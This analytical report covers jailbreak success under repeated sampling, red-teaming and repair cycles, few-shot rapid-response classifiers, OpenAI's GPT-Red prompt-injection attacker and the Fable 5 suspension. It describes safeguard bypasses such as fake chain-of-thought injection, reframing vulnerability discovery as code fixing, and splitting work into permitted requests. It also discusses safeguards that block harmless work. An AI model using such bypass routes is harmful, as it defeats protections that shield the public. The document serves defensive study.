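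*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the curve flattens. If every request had the same chance of success, the share still unanswered would shrink exponentially with more attempts. In practice, some requests are much harder than others. If half of the requests succeeded on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%, then after 100 attempts nearly all of the easy half would have succeeded but only about 10% of the hard half, for an overall rate of about 55%. After 1,000 attempts, the overall rate would be about 82%. If every request instead had the average chance of about 5%, the rate would pass 99% within 100 attempts.

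Feng and colleagues described this variation with a standard family of probability distributions and derived an approximate law for large N:

ASR ≈ 1 − C N^(−k)

The constants C and k depend on how the chance of success varies between requests. Using 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They found that an attack that starts out weaker can overtake another with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

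Both formulas approach 100% as N grows, partly because of their mathematical form. Feng and colleagues' distribution cannot include a group of requests whose chance of success is exactly zero. If a safeguard blocked every attempt at 10% of the requests, the true curve would level off at 90%, and an experiment with too few attempts might not show that plateau.

Biroli (2026) disputes the shape of the curve in *Escaping Alignment*. He tested five open-weight models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, making up to 10,000 attempts per request, and concluded that there is no clean power law because the exponent changes with the number of attempts. In his model, the share of requests that resist the attack eventually falls faster than any fixed power law predicts, which would be worse for defenders. Most of his attempts added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt,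 which an outsider can't do to a hosted model. However, a smaller test with altered letters gave similar results.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that adding a specially designed string to the prompt changes slow growth into exponential growth. Biroli argues that a limited set of test requests could also produce exponential growth, because once only the hardest request remains, its fixed chance of success determines the rest of the curve.

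### Repeated attempts on newer models

Most retests of the power law have used small or older models. The later conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* added o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found the attack similarly effective against it. GPT-4.1-mini, which Feng and colleagues used, is also well behind the flagship models of 2026.

The closest evidence for newer models comes from Franco's study, which used different attacks and far fewer attempts per request. In its strongest attack, an attacking model wrote several prompts, read the replies and developed the most promising prompts for up to three rounds. The attack succeeded on 8.52% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.02% of those to Fable 5 and 8.75% of those to Fable 5.1. Rounds after the first one or two added few successes.

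This looks different from the steady gains in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, but three rounds are too few to show the effect of thousands of attempts. The near-total failure of fixed disguises is better evidence about crude methods. Random spelling changes are also disguises, so the 2024 attack would probably do much worse against these models, although Franco did not test it.

Fable 5 resisted the strongest attack better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it declined to reply more often. It answered 56.1% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. Among the attempts that each model answered, the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The figures don't show whether Fable 5 would also decline harmless requests more often.

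The power law also assumes that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%, compared with near certainty for someone who can try forever. The attacker would need about 11 accounts on average. Without bans, the attack would need only computing time. With them, the attacker can still succeed, but must also pay for new accounts and risk exposure. Bans can't protect an open-weight model that the attacker has downloaded.

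### The precedent of image recognition

Image recognition researchers have worked on a similar problem since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a photograph. The most successful defense against these altered images, called adversarial examples, has been to train networks on them, much as developers train language models on known jailbreaks.

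Many other defenses looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them, known as an adaptive attack. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defenses and got past six completely and one partly. New jailbreak defenses that stop existing attacks may also fail against adaptive ones.

But the field did make progress. On a standard test with small pictures in ten categories, the best networks classified about 45% of images correctly under attack in 2017 and about 74% in 2024. Undefended networks get almost none right under the same attacks. After more than a decade, even the best networks were still not fully robust. Yet this test lets the attacker change each pixel only slightly, whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything.

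The comparison is too pessimistic in other respects. Attackers in these tests usually had full access to the network, while users of a hosted model see only its replies. An image classifier also has to label every picture in the test, whereas a language model can refuse, and its developer can add classifiers and ban accounts. The history of image recognition is good evidence that training alone will not make a neural network fully robust, but much weaker evidence of how well a system with several independent defenses can do.

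### Endless attacks at a rising cost

The attack surface is probably unbounded in the sense that no developer can find and remove every jailbreak, or prove that none are left, while keeping the model widely useful. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it similarly called full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. None of the theorems proves this for a complete system with classifiers, limits on use and account bans. But the theorems, the experiments and the record in image recognition together make it the most reasonable expectation.

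It doesn't follow that an attacker can always find a jailbreak at an affordable price. If a share p of an attacker's candidate prompts work and each one costs c to try, the average cost of finding a working prompt is

cost = c / p

If a developer makes p ten times smaller, the search costs ten times as much, even if infinitely many prompts still work. The same combinations were available against all four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so the differences in cost came mainly from how many combinations worked on each model. Developers can also raise c with account checks and bans.

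Encryption relies on the same principle. Trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys would break any message encrypted with a 128-bit key, so a successful attack is certain to exist. The message is safe because the search would take far too long. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts to the ciphers in common use, which gives some reason to trust estimates of how long an attack would take.

The effort a jailbreak takes is much less predictable, because attackers often find shortcuts. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random changes alone, but only 274 when they added many-shot jailbreaking. A developer's estimate of p therefore applies only to the methods that testers have tried. Xu and colleagues say research on defenses has fallen behind research on attacks partly because an attacker needs to find only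 one weakness.

The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker's skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success depended on the gap in general ability between them. The paper forecasts that an attacker of fixed ability, such as a human, will become less effective as target models improve. But attackers can use better models too. Franco's attacks used open-weight models modified not to refuse, and they involved no human expert.

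An attacker's total effort also depends on how often they have to search for a new prompt. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful text prompts, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average. Their method also searched separately for each harmful request, so someone with a 50-step project might have to run 50 searches. A universal jailbreak can therefore take far more effort to find and still require less effort overall.

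## How does continuous red-teaming work?

Continuous red-teaming is a cycle in which someone finds an attack, and the developer reproduces it, judges how serious it is, repairs the safeguards, checks the repair and keeps the attack as a test for later versions. The cycle is good at removing reported attacks, but even an intensive effort can miss others. OpenAI tested its safeguards more intensively before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026 than before any earlier launch, but the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing up to the launch.

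### Finding an attack

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That is about a month of work for a thousand A100s, processors that Nvidia introduced in 2020, or the equivalent on other chips. OpenAI used optimization, which changes a prompt in small steps and keeps the changes that raise its score. It also used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and test-time search, which uses extra computing power during the attack, for example to write many candidate prompts and develop the best.

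OpenAI also takes the strategies for its multi-turn jailbreak test from its own red-teamers' exercises. The attacker in that test can probe the model, adapt and escalate as the conversation goes on.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about ones that work for a single task. It expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would probably get stuck. If each of 50 turns had a 90% chance of success and the attacker couldn't retry, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 0.5%. This reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who splits the work into requests that need no jailbreak, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1.

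Four private red-teaming organizations began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3 and continued for more than a month. They had worked on earlier OpenAI launches, so they already knew the company's policies and safeguards. OpenAI gave them a connection that behaved like the product but also showed the classifiers' labels and the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block a reply. Real attackers don't see this information. It helps testers find weak points quickly, so their speed doesn't show how long an outsider would need.

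The UK institute had similar access, plus the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It developed universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its ability on public benchmarks.

Bounties bring in people the developer would not have thought to hire. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes a bounty on a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, for prizes of up to $15,000, and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic then put a later version online as a public challenge, and within a week four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The later version also refused far fewer harmless requests,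 so the larger crowd may not explain why it was broken when the prototype was not. Bounties do little to attract people who could gain more by keeping a jailbreak secret.

After release, live traffic becomes another source of test cases. The test set for GPT-5.6's monitoring system includes borderline and high-risk cases from real use, as well as conversations from OpenAI's technical investigations team. These cases show what people actually try, but they leave out attempts that no safeguard or investigator noticed.

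OpenAI can also replay old traffic before a launch. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and used automated labels to estimate how often the new model would break each policy. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. But the conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a cyberattack would probably opt out.

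### Reproducing it

The developer's engineers have to reproduce a reported attack on their own system. Otherwise they can't tell which safeguard failed or, later, whether a fix worked.

Jailbreaks are harder to reproduce than ordinary software bugs because a model's responses vary by chance. Hughes and colleagues found that their successful prompts worked only about 30% of the time when sent again. At that rate, an engineer who tried a reported prompt three times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time (0.7³ ≈ 34%) and might wrongly dismiss the report.

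The system may also have changed since the attack was discovered. OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5.6's policies and safeguards while the four organizations were testing them, so an attack that worked in the first week could fail in the fourth because OpenAI had fixed something else. The weakness might be gone, or the attack might work again with a small change to the prompt.

### Judging it

Programs do most of the judging, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tested 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An initial judge flagged apparent successes, which then went to three judging models for a majority vote. A panel like this can throw out false successes, but real successes that the initial judge missed never reach it.

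Small errors by a judge add up over many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, and a test counts the model as safe only if all 50 replies pass. A perfectly safe model would fail about 39% of the time. OpenAI warns of a similar problem in its multi-turn test, where a high score requires both the model and the automated grader to withstand every attack. OpenAI expects results to vary more as the attacker gets more attempts.

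The developer also has to decide which jailbreaks are most urgent. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave top priority to those that let the model complete long tasks as an agent. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, working with partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to its most capable hacking models. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and combines four measures, including how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover.

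Companies have no common standard for how severe a jailbreak is, and a developer has an interest in calling one minor, so a shared scale would help. Anthropic called the Amazon technique minor and rejected a hacker's claim altogether, though it may have been right both times.

### Repairing the safeguards

To fix a jailbreak, engineers can retrain the model, retrain a classifier, rewrite the policy that a classifier enforces, or change how they treat suspicious accounts. Retraining a classifier can be quicker because it doesn't require changing the model. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the model returned on July 1, about three weeks after its launch. The US government's restrictions were also in force for most of that time, so the fix alone may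 have taken less time.

OpenAI made most of its GPT-5.6 improvements in the systems around the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. Retraining lets the model use the whole context of a request, but it can also change behavior unrelated to the attack.

Repairs fail most visibly when they block legitimate work. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. Some of that activity is harmless, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

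Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can also make its replies to harmful ones less safe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added training data near the boundaries where earlier models refused too little or too much. In OpenAI's biology test, the model avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but the share of safe replies to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

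### Retesting

The simplest way to check a repair is to run the same attack again. OpenAI reran its strongest automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 after the repairs, and the attack's success rate had fallen to zero. An outside tester can provide a more independent check by looking for another way into the repaired system. The UK institute did this over several rounds, and its results were much less reassuring.

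SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on November 17. It received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant, tested with the biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark related to evading screening, although earlier models tested the same way had refused. On November 6, OpenAI provided updated variants for testing, including one that refused every request in the benchmark.

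Every variant with full production safeguards refused those requests throughout, so a tester who tried only the finished product would have missed that one layer had almost stopped working. Retesters can also have little time. In this case, SecureBio delivered its final report a week after receiving the updated variants, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

### Keeping the attack as a permanent test

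In regression testing, software engineers rerun old tests on each new version of a program, because a change in one place can bring back a fault in another. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra by rerunning old jailbreaks, and it also searched for new ones. Rerunning old jailbreaks can show only whether the model resists attacks OpenAI already knows.

Even a small update needs these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update card covers the new versions of Sol and Luna that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT on August 6. The July versions stayed in use in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work, so OpenAI had to protect two versions of each model at once. The August version of Sol scored higher than the July version on a measure of cybersecurity refusals based on real traffic (99.9%, up from 98.1%) but lower on one based on synthetic requests (98.2%, down from 99.8%).

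In August, the new model versions did about as well as their recent predecessors in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test. OpenAI calls the test "directional rather than definitive" and ran it at the lowest reasoning setting, since most people use the models that way. The update kept July's safeguards. In July, OpenAI had promised to run automated red-teaming continuously after release, but the August card has no section on what the red-teaming found, so outsiders can't tell how many new jailbreaks it found or how long the fixes took.

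A fixed test becomes less informative as developers train against it. OpenAI built its current tests of forbidden content around cases that its existing models handled badly, because newer models were getting nearly perfect scores on the older tests. Developers also have to keep adding attacks that other people publish to their tests.

AutoRedTeamer, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues described in 2025, automates that work. One AI agent reads recent research, proposes attacks based on it, writes the code and adds them to a library. Another agent starts from a broad category of risk, writes specific test requests, and chooses attacks from the library to run on them. It records what has worked and uses that to choose better combinations. On a standard set of harmful requests, the team reported a 20% higher attack success rate against Llama 3.1 70B than existing methods, with 46% less computation.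 A library like this can keep a developer up to date with known jailbreaks, but it won't contain one that its finder keeps secret unless the agent happens to invent it too.

### The newest models

Regression testing still finds problems in the latest models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's system card for the two models it released in November. OpenAI discloses that the models' resistance to jailbreaks declined in testing, and that it responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews such cards on his blog, praises the disclosure but describes the problem as only partly mitigated. The decline matters more because OpenAI rates both models "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework.

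Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can therefore tighten Fable's classifiers without taking abilities away from vetted researchers. OpenAI also has programs for trusted users, but it still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous help.

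The two companies' system cards also divide the subject differently. The chapter list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic treats prompt injection as part of agent safety, separately from safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers jailbreaks and prompt injection together in a chapter on robustness. Neither arrangement gives the public a common test of the two companies' newest models.

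### GPT-Red

OpenAI has gone furthest in automating the cycle for prompt injection rather than for jailbreaks. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training turns a model trained on text into a finished product.

The training used many simulated situations. Each one specified what counted as a successful attack and what GPT-Red could control, such as an email's body, a banner on a web page, part of a file or the output of a tool. A defending model came across the planted text while working on an ordinary task. GPT-Red could see the model's response and try again.

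OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when it caused a valid failure, such as making the defender follow the planted instruction. It rewarded the defenders for both resisting the attack and completing their original task. A defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to ignore every email and web page. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defenders at the same time, a method called self-play. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

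By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, as it had done with earlier, weaker attackers for each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI never released GPT-Red, to keep outsiders from using it.

| Attacker and type of attack | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers, indirect prompt injection | GPT-5.1 | 13% of scenarios |
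| GPT-Red, indirect prompt injection | GPT-5.1 | 84% of scenarios |
| Fake chain-of-thought, direct prompt injection | GPT-5.1 | Over 95% |
| Fake chain-of-thought, direct prompt injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | Under 10% |
| GPT-Red, direct prompt injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% of attempts |

These figures all measure prompt injection, not how often the model gives its own user forbidden help. An indirect injection usually means one that reaches the model through something it reads, while a direct one goes straight into its input.

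The 84% comes from OpenAI's copy of a test arena that other researchers had built. GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios and goals in this copy, so the result is strong evidence that it learned something general about attacking. The result is weaker evidence of how GPT-Red compares with people, because OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts or hours each side had.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack, which OpenAI describes as a new class of direct injection. The attack presumably works by imitating a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The drop from over 95% to under 10% shows that training on the attacker's discoveries can remove most of a serious weakness within a few versions.

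The 0.05% success rate needs the most caution. GPT-Red succeeded in about one in 2,000 attempts, in situations held out from training, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Sol could do much better. OpenAI says further self-play has already uncovered new threats that can break existing models.

GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It was given a description of the system and practiced on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the copy used after each attempt. It then used its attack on the live machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut an expensive item's price to the $0.50 minimum, had the machine order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested in July.

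### What people and machines each find

A trained attacker model seems to have the advantage over people when a program can recognize success and failed attempts matter little. It can also produce far more attacks. OpenAI began training automated attackers partly because human exercises produced useful examples, but too few and too similar to train a model on. Automated attackers can also find kinds of attack that people had apparently overlooked, such as the fake chain-of-thought attack.

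Automated search looks less effective against GPT-5.6. After a very large search, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak got through the safeguards on 10.0% of CyberGym tasks, while the UK institute often needed only hours to develop jailbreaks for long agent tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the institute could read the monitoring system's reasoning and OpenAI doesn't report how much of the institute's work people did by hand. Still, the automated search plainly missed universal jailbreaks that others could find.

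An expert's main advantage over random search is efficiency. FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks far more often than random search did, but mostly in the same domains. A developer could use low-effort random tests to see which domains are weak, and save its experts for domains where random search finds nothing.

People probably have their clearest advantage over automated attackers where the scoring rules are incomplete. Trajectory Labs' testers got working exploits with help from Fable 5.1 by asking only for things that Anthropic's policy permits. An automated attacker rewarded for forbidden replies would have received no reward in those sessions and would have learned to try something else. Once people have found such a gap, the developer can write a new rule for what counts as success and have a program search for variations.

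## How far does a fix reach once a jailbreak is found?

A fix usually stops the reported jailbreak and many close variants, but it does little against other techniques and often blocks some harmless requests. In a November 2024 experiment, a filter trained on one example of each attack cut the success rate of the same kind of attack by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed the jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it gave no figure for variants.

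### What each kind of repair covers

A developer can retrain the model, retrain a classifier, change the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests, or ban the accounts that used the jailbreak.

Retraining the model is usually the slowest fix. It changes the weights the model uses for every task, so engineers have to check that the new refusals haven't made it worse at other things, such as coding. Changes can be quicker before a launch, when no customers depend on the model yet. The new refusals apply wherever the retrained version runs, even without the developer's classifiers, but they don't affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

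Retraining a classifier doesn't change the model, so engineers have less to check. But a classifier covers only its own subject, so a better cybersecurity classifier does nothing to stop jailbreaks in biology.

Changing a threshold can take minutes, because an engineer changes only one number. A classifier gives each request a score s and blocks the request if s is at least t, the threshold. Two probabilities describe the result:

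share of jailbreaks blocked = P(s ≥ t | jailbreak)

share of harmless requests blocked = P(s ≥ t | harmless)

Lowering the threshold t can raise both the share of jailbreaks blocked and the share of ordinary requests blocked, and it never lowers either. It can stop jailbreaks that nobody has reported, as long as the classifier already gives them somewhat suspicious scores. If a jailbreak scores about the same as an ordinary request, the developer can only stop it this way by blocking ordinary requests too. Retraining the classifier changes the scores themselves, so it can block more jailbreaks without blocking more ordinary requests.

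A ban takes effect immediately and stops the user from trying other techniques, at least until they open another account, but everyone else can still use the jailbreak. The developer also needs records to identify which accounts used it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to research and respond to jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this policy hurts its relations with customers.

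These repairs work well together. A developer could ban the accounts and lower the threshold on the first day, then raise it again once a retrained classifier is ready.

### Training a filter on a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, New York University and the research program MATS, proposed that developers plan for some jailbreaks to succeed. Outsiders had publicly broken even strong new defenses within hours of their release. The paper suggested watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking each whole class after seeing only a few examples.

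In the main step, which the team calls jailbreak proliferation, a language model receives a successful jailbreak, summarizes its strategy, and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. The team used an open-weight Llama model to generate 1,000 such prompts for each technique. In the most successful version of the method, they then trained a small classifier on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. The classifier checks each request before it reaches the main model.

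They tested the method on six published techniques, including ciphers, many-shot jailbreaking and conversations that escalate gradually. For each technique, they also prepared a variant that the classifier had never seen. For example, a classifier trained on two kinds of code had to recognize requests in Morse code. The main models were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. The harmful requests in the tests differed from those in training.

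With one observed example of each technique, the classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for the kind of attack it had seen and 93.6% for variants. These reductions are relative to the original success rate, so if both had worked half the time, the kind it had seen would now work 0.2% of the time and a variant 3.2%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 18% for the kind it had seen and 96% for a variant. An attacker who can keep trying might still get through with a variant, so the developer would also need to limit attempts or ban accounts.

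Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on repeated copies of the one observed jailbreak, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 generated prompts per technique, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The success rate was roughly 40% lower when the most capable model wrote the prompts than when the least capable one did, although it did not fall steadily across the models in between.

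Not all of the generated prompts were useful. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. Training a classifier to block prompts like this one could teach it to block harmless requests.

The team compared the classifier with four other defenses. In one, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed jailbreaks and the generated prompts. After one example of each technique, these patterns reduced attack success more than 15-fold on the kind of attack seen, but they worked much less well on variants. In the detective-novel chatbot example, a filter that matches the butler prompt likewise misses the inspector's diary.

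Peng and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests using WildChat, a collection of real questions that people had sent to ChatGPT. All five defenses increased refusals, but the retrained classifier did so only slightly. The team had set the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data the same as before, so the classifier improved mainly by getting better at telling jailbreaks from harmless requests.

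The effect on harmless requests could be larger in a real product. The harmless training examples came from WildChat, as did the test questions, so the classifier had partly adapted to the kind of question in the test, as the team acknowledges. The collection left out material that automated tools had flagged as inappropriate, so it probably contained few harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a security engineer's question about an exploit. A classifier is most likely to block these requests by mistake.

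The experiment also doesn't show how well the repaired classifier would resist an adaptive attack. The team chose the variants in advance, while a real attacker could study what the new classifier blocks and adjust. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may design attacks that exploit it.

The benefit probably shrinks when later attacks are less similar. When Kang and colleagues trained a model to refuse 100 varied jailbreaks, it explicitly refused fewer than half of the prompts in each test set. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Kang and colleagues trained the model itself instead of a separate classifier and did not generate more examples.

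Rapid response also depends on the developer learning about the jailbreak in time. In their experiment, Peng and colleagues assumed that a check after each reply could recognize a successful attack. Even with such a check, the first attacker has already received the reply, so repairing the filter afterwards would be too late if that reply could cause a catastrophe. They therefore expect the method to work best when a single failure does little harm and an attacker needs a long series of replies.

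### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, only to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards.

Amazon researchers soon got past the safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounty program and now runs Luta Security. She described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual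 steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that asking a model to fix code can help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. The attacker can then compare the corrected code with the original to see where the flaw was, as attackers do with published patches.

Amazon called US officials about its findings on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without elaborating.

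The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

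Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The government attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

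### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release new models.

The administration considered the jailbreak serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

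Moussouris disagreed with both sides because she thought the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and had not bypassed a guardrail. People who protect software need a model to fix bugs, explain why each fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they wrote that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

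Public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass could do. The company's comparison with weaker models is specific enough for others to check, and Moussouris's description of the report includes nothing close to Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

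Still, Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The government may also have had other information. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Nolan cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

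The administration also objected to how Anthropic responded. Sacks wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it's hard to tell who is right.

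Response speed matters whichever account is correct. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed and relies on finding and fixing them before they do much harm. If the people who receive a report think the jailbreak is minor, they have less reason to hurry, and an outsider who thinks it is serious may see the delay as negligence. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that since nobody can make a language model unhackable, the important questions are how severe a breach is and how quickly countermeasures take effect.

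### What the new classifier stopped, and what it cost

The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company did not publish a figure for variants, such as requests that describe the same task differently. The experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that the classifier would stop many variants but do less well on them than on the original. That experiment used other attacks and much older models, so the size of the gap is unknown.

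For the requests in Amazon's report, the fix may have kept very little from attackers. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix is more valuable if the same technique would have worked on harder code, where Fable can find flaws that Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic did not report testing this.

Anthropic's rules show why this technique is hard to block cleanly. In a post published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block the two most dangerous, which include writing malware and developing exploits. The third, "low-risk dual use", includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and many of these requests fall within the safety margin. The fourth is benign use, which includes debugging and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities. The Amazon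 researchers made a request that looks benign and got information from the low-risk dual use category. A classifier that blocks this technique will probably also block some people who only want their code fixed.

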